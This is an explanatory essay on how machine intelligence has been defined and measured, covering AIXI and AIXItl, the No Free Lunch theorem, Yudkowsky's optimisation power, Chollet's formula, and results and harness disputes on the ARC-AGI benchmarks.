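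Hutter found an algorithm that avoids the large multiplying factor. It searches all possible proofs for ones showing that a given program solves the problem within a given time, and it spends most of its time running the program with the best limit proven so far. For large inputs, it is at most about five times slower than the fastest program that has such a proof, provided the time limit is quick to calculate. When multiplying n-by-n matrices, for example, it would eventually match the known method that takes about n^2.81 steps instead of n^3, and any faster method with a suitable proof.

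The heavy computation is now in finding the proof. Hutter's bound allows more than 40 × 2^(l+1) steps for a proof of l bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, that is over 10^302 steps. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous", but adds that researchers have applied Levin search successfully with enough care. He expects the same to be possible here.

AIXItl is Hutter's computable version of AIXI. It considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most time t per turn. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. AIXItl accepts a program only if it has found a proof that the program never overestimates its reward, then takes the action with the highest estimate among the accepted programs. Hutter proves that AIXItl does at least as well as any agent within the same length and time limits, provided there is a short enough proof of how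 well that agent performs.

Each turn takes on the order of t · 2^l steps, and the initial search for proofs takes far longer. A computer a thousand times faster could raise l by ten bits, slightly more than one typed character. Hutter thinks a direct implementation would be feasible for toy environments at best. He concedes that AIXItl's "blind exhaustive search" for proofs makes it inferior to human thinking, but "only" in computation time, not in the quality of its actions.

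### The No Free Lunch theorem

Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, have argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem concerns functions that assign one of finitely many values to each of finitely many points. A search procedure examines the points one at a time, never the same one twice, and may use the values it has seen to choose the next point. Wolpert and Macready proved that if all such functions are equally likely, every procedure has the same probability of producing any given sequence of values. All procedures therefore perform equally well on average by any measure that depends only on those values, such as the number of tries needed to find the highest value.

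There are only eight functions from three points to the values 0 and 1, so we can check every case. The fixed procedure examines points 1, 2 and 3 in order. The adaptive procedure starts at point 2. If it finds a 0 there, it goes to point 3 and then point 1. If it finds a 1, it goes to point 1 and then point 3.

| Values at points 1, 2, 3 | Fixed procedure sees | Tries to find a 1 | Adaptive procedure sees | Tries to find a 1 |
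|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | none exists | 0, 0, 0 | none exists |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Total tries | | 11 | | 11 |

Each procedure encounters each of the eight sequences exactly once, and both need 11 tries in total. Whatever values a procedure has found so far, half of the remaining functions have a 0 at the next point and half have a 1, so past values give no information about future ones.

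The theorem's exact condition is slightly weaker than all functions being equally likely. It only requires that functions with the same values in a different arrangement be equally likely, as Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) explain in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*. For example, three functions in the table have exactly one 1, and each procedure needs six tries in total for those three.

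Legg and Hutter reply that their measure doesn't make the functions equally likely. Suppose the 1 is at point 1 with probability 1/2 and at points 2 and 3 with probability 1/4 each, perhaps because "the first point" has the shortest description. The fixed procedure now needs 1.75 tries on average and the adaptive one 2.25. Everitt and colleagues prove that simplicity weighting breaks the tie this way for every sufficiently large set of points. A program can specify the first point in a fixed number of bits, but most positions in a set of N points take about log2(N) bits.

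This answers the theorem only if simplicity weighting is reasonable. Everitt and colleagues point out that almost all functions are close to random noise, so treating all functions as equally likely means assuming that most problems have almost no pattern. They think it more natural to assume that some unknown program generated the problem. If coin tosses determine each bit of that program, short programs come up more often, and so do the simple functions they generate. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), however, rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, though it supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments.

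Simplicity weighting helps search less than one might expect. A function that is 0 everywhere except at one point has a short description, but if the point could be anywhere, every procedure has to examine about half the points on average. Everitt and colleagues show that because of such functions, the expected number of tries grows in proportion to the number of points, whatever the procedure. They add that the proportion can be on the order of 2^−100 for some procedures, so this doesn't prevent large differences between procedures in practice.

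Prediction is easier than search in this respect. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), a preference for simple patterns is enough to learn from data that contain them. A search algorithm also has to find the solution, and a simple problem may contain no clues to where it is.

### The choice of reference machine

A more serious difficulty is that simplicity depends on the reference machine. Any universal computer can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most a constant number of bits. But each bit of difference changes the environment's weight by a factor of two, and the constant can be large.

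In the three-environment example, we could use a new reference machine that produces chess if the first bit of its program is 1, and otherwise runs the remaining bits as the old machine would. The complexity of chess then falls from 12 bits to one, while that of Levers and Lamps rises by one bit each. The specialist's score rises to 0.5 and the generalist's falls to 0.0375, so their order reverses although neither agent has changed.

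Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that agents' rankings could shift between versions of the measure. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that on any version, an AIXI built on an unsuitable machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also proved that every computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some version.

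The main construction takes any computable way of behaving and chooses a reference machine on which one particular world has a very short program. This world behaves normally while the agent keeps to the chosen behaviour, but gives no reward after the first deviation. An AIXI built on this machine considers that world likely from the start, so it conforms unless it already expects almost no reward. Nothing it observes while conforming is evidence against the penalty. In one example, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the chosen behaviour gets only every third bit right. AIXI follows it and does worse than an agent that guesses at random.

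A pure predictor does not have this problem, because the data that correct it arrive whatever it predicts. An odd reference machine causes it to make at most a fixed number of extra mistakes. An agent gets some data only by acting, and a bad prior can deter it from the action that would expose the error. AIXItl is vulnerable too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, describes a prior that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

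One reply is that such machines are contrived and should not count. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the size of the reference machine, and expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they imitate one another, but the calculation had no stable solution. Another proposal would require that the chosen machine and a familiar one can each imitate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter object that somebody then has to choose the familiar machine.

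Their figures also suggest that many bad machines would pass this test. The bad machine needs only ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one for AIXI to conform to the chosen behaviour whenever it expects a reward above 0.001. For the ordinary machine to imitate the bad one, the translation has to describe little more than the ordinary machine, the threshold and the chosen behaviour, and this description is short if the behaviour is to do nothing.

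Others have tried to improve the agent. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp is a variant of AIXI that explores more, and its average performance approaches the optimum for any choice of reference machine. But it has to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because nothing it does afterwards makes any difference. Even fixing the agent would still leave the measure dependent on the reference machine.

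Leike and Hutter prove that no agent outperforms another in every environment. If one agent does better than another somewhere, there is also a computable environment that rewards the second and punishes the first. Which of two agents ranks higher therefore always depends on the weights, and Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies a further assumption behind the formula, that all environments can be compared on a single scale.

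In practice, researchers who want to calculate a score have to choose the tasks and weights themselves. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which relates intelligence to energy use, starts from Legg and Hutter's formula but replaces the infinite sum with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. This makes the score computable, but it no longer covers all computable environments.

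## Intelligence as optimisation divided by resources

Exhaustive search and the Held–Karp algorithm find the same shortest tour of 20 cities, so universal intelligence, which does not account for computation, cannot distinguish them. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (October 2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a definition that can, describing intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

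### What each word excludes

To optimise, in this sense, is to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. A rock that stays put does not do this, because saying that it prefers its location to all others predicts nothing beyond the fact that it stays there. Yudkowsky discusses a similar case, a coin that always lands heads. That description already predicts every toss, so there is no need to add that the coin wants to land heads.

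Describing a process as optimisation is useful when people can predict its outcome but not the steps it will take. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport in a foreign city. The visitor can predict the destination but not the turns. Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers could expect it to win without knowing which moves it would make.

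*The ground of optimization* (2020), an essay on LessWrong, proposes a different test: disturb a system and see whether it still reaches the same result. A rock on flat ground fails because it stays wherever it is kicked. A ball in a valley passes weakly, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes but a barrier would stop it. Adding a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot could lift the ball over the barrier.

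The "cross-domain" requirement excludes bees, beavers and Deep Blue. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work. A human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue could beat Garry Kasparov at chess, but it could not optimise in any other domain.

The word "efficient" excludes brute force, which may reach the same result as a clever method but uses far more resources. It also ranks human engineers above natural selection, which optimises across many domains but much more slowly. Yudkowsky suggests that people are faster because they can abstract over a search space instead of trying each option in it. He presents this as a hypothesis about human intelligence and not as part of the definition, so the definition doesn't require any particular inner process.

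### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky measures the optimisation part by asking how small a target the system hit. For an outcome x,

optimisation power = −log2 (number of outcomes at least as good as x / number of all outcomes).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so this is −log2(2/8) = 2 bits of optimisation. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. A one-in-a-million outcome is about 20 bits, and the shortest tour of 20 cities, if there is only one, is about 56. Bits from independent problems add up, so a result in the best quarter on one problem (2 bits) and a result in the best eighth on another (3 bits) have a joint probability of 1/32, or 5 bits.

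If there are infinitely many outcomes, or some are more likely than others, the count has to be replaced with the probability of getting a result at least this good without an optimiser. A high score means this probability is low and is therefore also evidence that an optimiser was at work.

The formula uses only the order of preference. Yudkowsky avoids numerical values because they have no fixed scale. Adding 3 to all of an agent's values, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves its preferences unchanged, so different agents' values are not directly comparable. But the order alone leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a variant that compares each outcome's value with that of the worst one. However, adding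 a very bad outcome can push that score towards zero, even if the outcome has no chance of happening.

### Bits per evaluation

The simplest way to include efficiency is to divide the bits of optimisation by the resources used. For 20 cities, exhaustive search and Held–Karp both achieve 56 bits. If measuring a tour counts as one step, exhaustive search takes about 145 million times as many steps as Held–Karp, so its score is lower by the same factor.

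That comparison works because both programs reach the same result. The nearest-neighbour rule takes only about 400 steps but returns a worse tour. If that tour were among the best billionth of all possible tours, it would be worth 30 bits, and the rule would score more than half a million times higher than Held–Karp. Perhaps a fast approximation deserves some credit, but taking the division literally leads to a much stranger ranking.

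This calculation follows directly from the definition, but it is not a published result. Suppose an exhaustive sampler looks for a one-in-a-million outcome by trying candidates at random until it finds one, which takes about a million evaluations. A better searcher uses some pattern in the problem and needs a thousand. A third system draws one candidate at random and stops.

| System | Evaluations | Bits | Bits per evaluation |
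|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive sampler | 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.00002 |
| Better searcher | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 |
| One random draw | 1 | 1.44 on average | 1.44 |

A random draw is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the share u of outcomes at least as good as the one drawn is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, assuming a large set of outcomes without ties. The average of −log2(u) over that range is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. The system that guesses once therefore scores about 70 times higher than the better searcher, although it has almost no chance of finding what both are looking for.

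The sampler gets fewer bits of optimisation per evaluation as it makes more draws. On average, the best of n random draws yields (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/ln 2 bits, which is 10.8 bits for a thousand draws and 20.8 for a million. Once n is large, doubling the number of draws adds only about one bit.

The ratio makes sense only if the target or the budget is fixed. With a target of 20 bits, the better searcher needs a thousandth of the random sampler's evaluations. With a budget of a thousand evaluations, it reaches 20 bits and the sampler about 10.8. Another possible fix is to subtract the base-2 logarithm of the number of evaluations from the bits achieved, instead of dividing. Random sampling then averages between 0.8 and 1.5 bits regardless of the number of evaluations, while the better searcher scores 10. This score is roughly the number of times a system has halved the evaluations that random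 sampling would need.

Yudkowsky noticed a related problem within days. His follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, compares a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve the same number of bits per operation, but he thought the second was probably the better design. It may be far better, because if each guess took one operation, blind guessing could reach about 40 bits with a trillion operations but would need more than a trillion times as many to reach 80.

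He conceded that dividing by total resources was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering. One mind would rank above another if it did better with the same resources, and some pairs would go unranked. A reader added that nobody knew how either mind in the example would perform with the other's budget. A mind might use twice the computing power well or gain nothing from it, so a single measurement is weak evidence of which is better.

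### Wealth and the price of resources

Optimisation power is divided by resources because wealth and power also help people to achieve unlikely goals, as the economist Robin Hanson pointed out in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gives an example in *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* (2011). If Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he could achieve far more in many environments, but few people would call him more intelligent. He therefore divides optimisation power by the resources used. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) uses the same formula as an "imprecise" working definition, and adds that if two agents have equal optimisation power but one needs far fewer resources, that one seems to optimise more intelligently.

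Dividing by resources is convincing when agents are equally successful, but otherwise it overcorrects. If Muehlhauser spent a thousand times as much as before and achieved twice as many bits, his score would fall by a factor of 500, even though the gift had no effect on his mind. The example supports only comparing people with equal means.

Hanson objected that "dividing by the resources used" made little sense and recommended a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on each input. It would show, for example, how much a system's results improve when it gets more memory and nothing else changes. Unlike a single ratio, it could cover performance at many levels of resources. Yudkowsky replied that a production function would be hard to apply to a whole mind, because an observer may not know what the mind is trying to achieve or how it divides up its work, and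 ideas are difficult to count as inputs. If someone draws on a thousand memories to write an essay, there is no obvious way to total the resources used.

Even ordinary computing resources have no common unit. Held–Karp takes far fewer steps than exhaustive search but needs about 21 million table entries for 20 cities, whereas exhaustive search needs almost no memory. Neither program uses less of both resources, so a partial ordering cannot rank them. Giving each resource a weight makes the choice easy here, because exhaustive search would come out ahead only if storing one entry counted as much as about 2.9 billion steps. When two programs are closer, which one looks more intelligent depends on the weights.

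Yudkowsky considers where such prices could come from. Suppose a mind would give up two units of processing for one unit of memory. Memory may really be twice as valuable, or the mind may be using its processor poorly, and an observer can't tell which. Market prices would work for many purposes, but they depend on the judgment of the people who trade. They don't help measure the intelligence of an entire economy, since a more capable economy might value the same resources differently.

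By 2013 Yudkowsky was more cautious about the definition. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* concerns the mathematician I. J. Good's idea that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on. Yudkowsky again defines intelligence in terms of steering, breadth and efficiency, but warns that he devised this definition for other purposes and that it may not suit this question. The narrowness of a target has no direct counterpart in most historical data. He gives the example of early scientists asking why fire is hot, who would have built a mistaken theory into the question if they had defined fire as the release of phlogiston. He therefore suggests starting from a loose description of intelligence as the "smartish stuff coming out of brains".

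### The choice of baseline

One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that its score, measured in bits, depended mostly on the size of the problem space and ignored the number of trials. Dividing by resources addresses the second complaint but not the first. Someone who orders the cheapest dish from a menu of eight scores 3 bits. The same choice from a menu of 1,024 scores 10 bits, even if both menus list the cheapest dish first.

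A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* proposed two tasks that make the problem worse. In the first, a program must output ten million bits with no two neighbouring bits different. Only two outputs qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. In the second, the ten million bits must form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Many more outputs qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, even though writing the song is clearly harder. Dividing by resources doesn't help, because printing zeros also takes less computation.

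Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy because a person immediately sees a short program that solves it. It would be harder than the second for a system that could only submit guesses to a black box and learn whether they were right. He treats how impressive a solution looks to people as a separate, more complicated quantity that depends on what they find obvious. This defence of the formula is consistent, but it makes the formula much less useful as a measure of intelligence, because the bits measure only the result and not the ability to see that a short program will do, which is close to what Held and Karp contributed.

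A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and another that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, yet the first result scores far more bits. If the baseline is instead a person who presses one of the buttons at random, the best world has a probability of one half and scores only one bit. The right baseline also depends on the surroundings, since a taco is easier to find in Berkeley than in a desert. The commenter concluded that constructing the baseline was essentially the whole problem, because it requires knowing in advance which results are easy.

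### Counting domains

The formula applies to one set of outcomes at a time, so it does not show how to combine a score for chess with one for dam-building. Adding up the bits rewards repetition. If a win at chess were worth 20 bits, a hundred independent wins would be worth 2,000, although the program would have used the same skill each time.

We could instead count the domains in which a system reaches some minimum score. Suppose a specialist scores 60 bits at chess and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist scores 10 bits each at chess, dam-building and hive-building. The specialist wins on total bits, 60 to 30. If 5 bits is enough for a domain to count, the generalist wins by three domains to one. But the count depends on how domains are divided, and the definition has no rule for dividing them. If openings, middlegames and endgames were listed as separate domains, and both systems passed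 in all three, the score would be five to three.

MIRI suggests measuring intelligence over a standard distribution of preferences and environments, with a penalty for using resources. The weights could reflect what people care about, so that science would count for more than abstract painting, and success in the solar system for more than success inside a black hole. This would produce a usable score, but different people would choose different weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no non-arbitrary way to reduce success across many goals and environments to a single quantity. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. The choice of domains could decide almost any comparison involving such systems.

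Some kinds of breadth may matter more than others. *“Intelligence” → “Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness”* (2025), a LessWrong post about the risk of AI taking power, singles out the ability to keep trying after failure, find unusual uses for whatever is available, and see a problem in an entirely new way. A commenter replied that cross-domain optimisation already covered these abilities, since searching for the best solution implies persistence and crossing domains implies using unexpected resources. The post's author agreed that the idea was not new, but wanted to describe a narrower mechanism to clarify which less general kinds of optimisation might be safer.

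The post also argues that the language models of 2025 did difficult work with little of this ability, mainly by knowing a lot and spotting useful connections. If so, a system can handle many kinds of tasks without being resourceful.

*General intelligence*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, explains the bee-and-beaver illustration in terms of learning. Bees and beavers are born with their building skills, while people can learn a huge variety of domains they have no specific instincts for. On that reading, the illustration is about a system's ability to learn new domains rather than the list of domains it has already mastered, because the engineer who designs the honeycomb dam first had to learn about both hives and dams.

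## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Chollet argued that a program's skill at a task is weak evidence of its intelligence, because developers can keep raising the skill by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded to run tests based on this idea, calls this "buying" skill.

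Suppose two students reach the same standard in Portuguese, one after 100 lessons and the other after 300. The first looks like the better learner, unless that student already spoke Spanish. Chollet's measure, skill-acquisition efficiency, is how much new skill a system gains relative to the priors (such as Spanish) and experience (such as lessons) it uses. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a system's intelligence lay mostly in what it knew, whereas Chollet's measure gives a system less credit for a new skill if it relied on more prior knowledge to learn it.

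### Chollet's formula

In words, and leaving out some detail,

intelligence = the average, over many tasks, of value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. The full formula also allows for different courses of training, or curricula, that could lead to the same skill:

I = average over tasks T of [ w(T) · θ(T) · Σ p(C) · GD(T, C) / (P(T) + E(T, C)) ]

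For each task T, θ(T) is the required level of skill and w(T) is the value somebody places on reaching it. The sum is over every curriculum C that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of C.

The other terms use Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task at the required level, and let H(S) be its length in bits. H(S | X) is the number of bits needed to specify S given X.

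- Priors, P(T), are the share of the solution that the system contains before training: [H(S) − H(S | start)] / H(S).
- Experience, E(T, C), is the relevant information that the system receives during training, also as a share of H(S). Information that the system already had adds nothing.
- Generalisation difficulty, GD(T, C), is H(S | training solution, start) / H(S). This is the share still missing for someone who has the system's initial state and the shortest perfect solution to the training cases.

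Suppose three learners reach the same skill level at a new card game whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The figures are invented, and simplified so that the three parts add up to 1,000.

| Learner | Priors | Experience | Left to work out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 200 bits | 500 bits | 300 bits | 300/700 = 0.43 |
| Program with an expert's rules built in | 800 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits | 100/900 = 0.11 |
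| Program drilled on almost every position | 200 bits | 750 bits | 50 bits | 50/950 = 0.05 |

All three play equally well, but the two programs score far below the novice because people supplied nearly everything the programs needed. A program that started with the complete solution would score zero.

No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so the formula does not give a number for any real person or program. Like universal intelligence, the formula also depends on the choice of reference machine, and someone has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet's practical answer was a test that holds most of the formula's terms roughly constant.

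### An example puzzle

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, usually about three, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Here is one pair in the style of a public puzzle, with G for green, Y for yellow and dots for black:

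```
Before             After
. G G G . .        . G G G . .
. G . G . .        . G Y G . .
. G G G . .        . G G G . .
. . . . G G        . . . . G G
. . . . G .        . . . . G .
```

The space inside the green ring has turned yellow. The bottom right-hand square has green above it and to its left but stays black, which suggests that the edge of the grid does not count as a wall. This pair does not settle the rule, because it fits "Turn a black square yellow if the squares immediately to its left and right are green" equally well. A second pair, with a wider space inside the ring, would rule that out.

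Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles hidden for testing, so memorised answers should not help. Every test-taker sees the same few examples, which limits experience. Chollet limited priors by using only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as object persistence, small numbers and simple geometry. The score then depends mainly on how well a solver can work out new rules from those examples and that knowledge.

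The blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) questions whether human minds work with priors at all, and suggests that a prior is only an awkward summary of what someone believes. This is a more serious problem for the formula than for the test, because the formula needs an exact value for P, while the test only requires that the puzzles rely on nothing that most people lack.

### Exhaustive program search on ARC-AGI-1

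A form of brute force won the first public contest, held in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The winner, Johan Sokrates Wind, wrote roughly 140 operations on grids, such as cropping and rotating, and a program that tried chains of them until one reproduced the example pairs. With 140 operations, there are about 2.7 million chains of three and 380 million chains of four, few enough for a computer to search, but about 3 × 10^21 chains of ten, which is too many.

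Wind's program solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. Chollet and his colleagues later found that the contest's entries, most of which used some kind of program search, had together solved 49 percent. Success on those puzzles was therefore poor evidence of the ability Chollet wanted to measure.

Chollet's formula does not penalize brute-force search itself, so any penalty has to come from the design of the tests. Wind's operations count as priors, but the program learned each rule from the same few examples that a person would see, and the formula ignores how many chains the program tried. Chollet mentions that a measure could also include efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk, but leaves these out. A learner that tried every possible program, shortest first, would need very few priors and examples, so it could score extremely well on Chollet's formula, just as AIXI does on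 Legg and Hutter's.

Language models took longer to make progress. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), said that they had gone from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3, trained on the public training puzzles, scored 75.7 percent within a $10,000 limit on computing costs. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5 percent, a gain of about 1.6 points for each doubling. Chollet thought o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not.

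### ARC-AGI-2 and guided program search

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but excludes the kinds of puzzle that exhaustive program search could solve. Its puzzles often combine several rules, or change how a rule applies depending on what else is in the grid, so a short chain of operations rarely solves them. To make sure people could still solve them, ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

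The new test remained difficult for AI systems for about a year. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), 1,455 teams entered that year's contest, and the best system solved 24 percent of the hidden puzzles at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6 percent and a system that repeatedly revised a model's answers scored 54 percent. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores for commercial and open models, now lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent.

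Contest entries, which have to run offline on limited hardware, improved almost as much. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the ARC Prize foundation committed to running the contest until an efficient open-source system reached 85 percent. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams reached that score in the results of 4 December 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 percent.

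Several of the successful systems still search for programs, but a language model now generates the candidates. According to The Decoder, the company Poetiq had GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, then ran the program, checked it and corrected its errors. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of an open model wrote and tested programs independently, while another component inspected their solutions and revised the answers. It scored 87.22 percent on the contest's public leaderboard. The 2020 program tried whatever chains its language allowed, while a language model generates rules that look plausible for the particular grid, which is closer to the selective search Newell and Simon described.

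A search can also be selective without a language model. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents AlexNot, a system that contains no neural network and whose reasoning a person can read step by step. AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples, on the principle that a short program that reproduces the data has probably captured the rule. It starts with a population of candidate programs, then keeps and modifies the better ones, using hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge to decide what to try.

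AlexNot solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and $0.000035 per puzzle, which is over 5,000 times cheaper than the 2025 winner. Case and Danger compare this score with the top three results of 2025, but those came from hidden puzzles, so the comparison is less secure. They also combined AlexNot with the 2025 winner and reached 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard, so AlexNot evidently solves some puzzles that the winner, a neural system, misses. Symbolic search can therefore do more on ARC-AGI-2 than the benchmark's designers may have expected, but it remains far behind the systems of 2026.

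### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions. Players must discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score, called relative human action efficiency, compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline.

Each action gives the player information about the game, so the number of actions is a rough measure of experience, the E in Chollet's formula. Counting actions also penalizes blind trial and error. If a game has five possible actions, there are about 95 trillion sequences of 20, and every action a player tries lowers its score. Only actions in the game count, so a player that has worked out the rules can try any number of moves in its head, or in a program it has written, without lowering its score.

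Models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports results for OpenAI's next model under two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do during a test. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and summarises long histories. Both tests used semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish.

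The table shows scores and total costs (rounded to the nearest $100) at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Provider adapter: score | Standard harness: cost | Provider adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
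| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan ahead. In a comment published by OpenAI, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the model a step change, including in "how efficiently it learns".

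Higher reasoning effort generally cost less, because the model needed fewer actions and therefore fewer rounds of computation. With the standard harness, maximum effort cost 46 percent less than medium effort and scored 24 points more. Exhaustive search, by contrast, costs more as its success rate rises, because it needs more trials. This is good evidence that Astra replaced trial and error in the games with reasoning. It does not show whether the reasoning was selective, since the model could have considered and rejected many ideas before each action.

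### The harness dispute

The two harnesses came out of a dispute that began with GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 percent. The score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and completed the game Pokémon FireRed. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed much of the model's confusion on the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

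OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on these games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. This was still below the average human tester's score, which OpenAI estimated at 48 percent from the official gameplay records.

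The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize responded that it used the same setup for every company to make the comparison fair. Chollet, however, accepted general-purpose settings available to all of a company's customers, but not harnesses designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and costs. ARC Prize has since published results for both harnesses.

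Later models show the same gap. The scores below come from Faisal and ARC Prize. ARC Prize's table does not list the harness used for Claude Fable 5.2's higher score, but it was presumably the adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

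The choice of harness changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, while Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points without it. With the adapter, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon are nearly tied, but without it they are 31 points apart.

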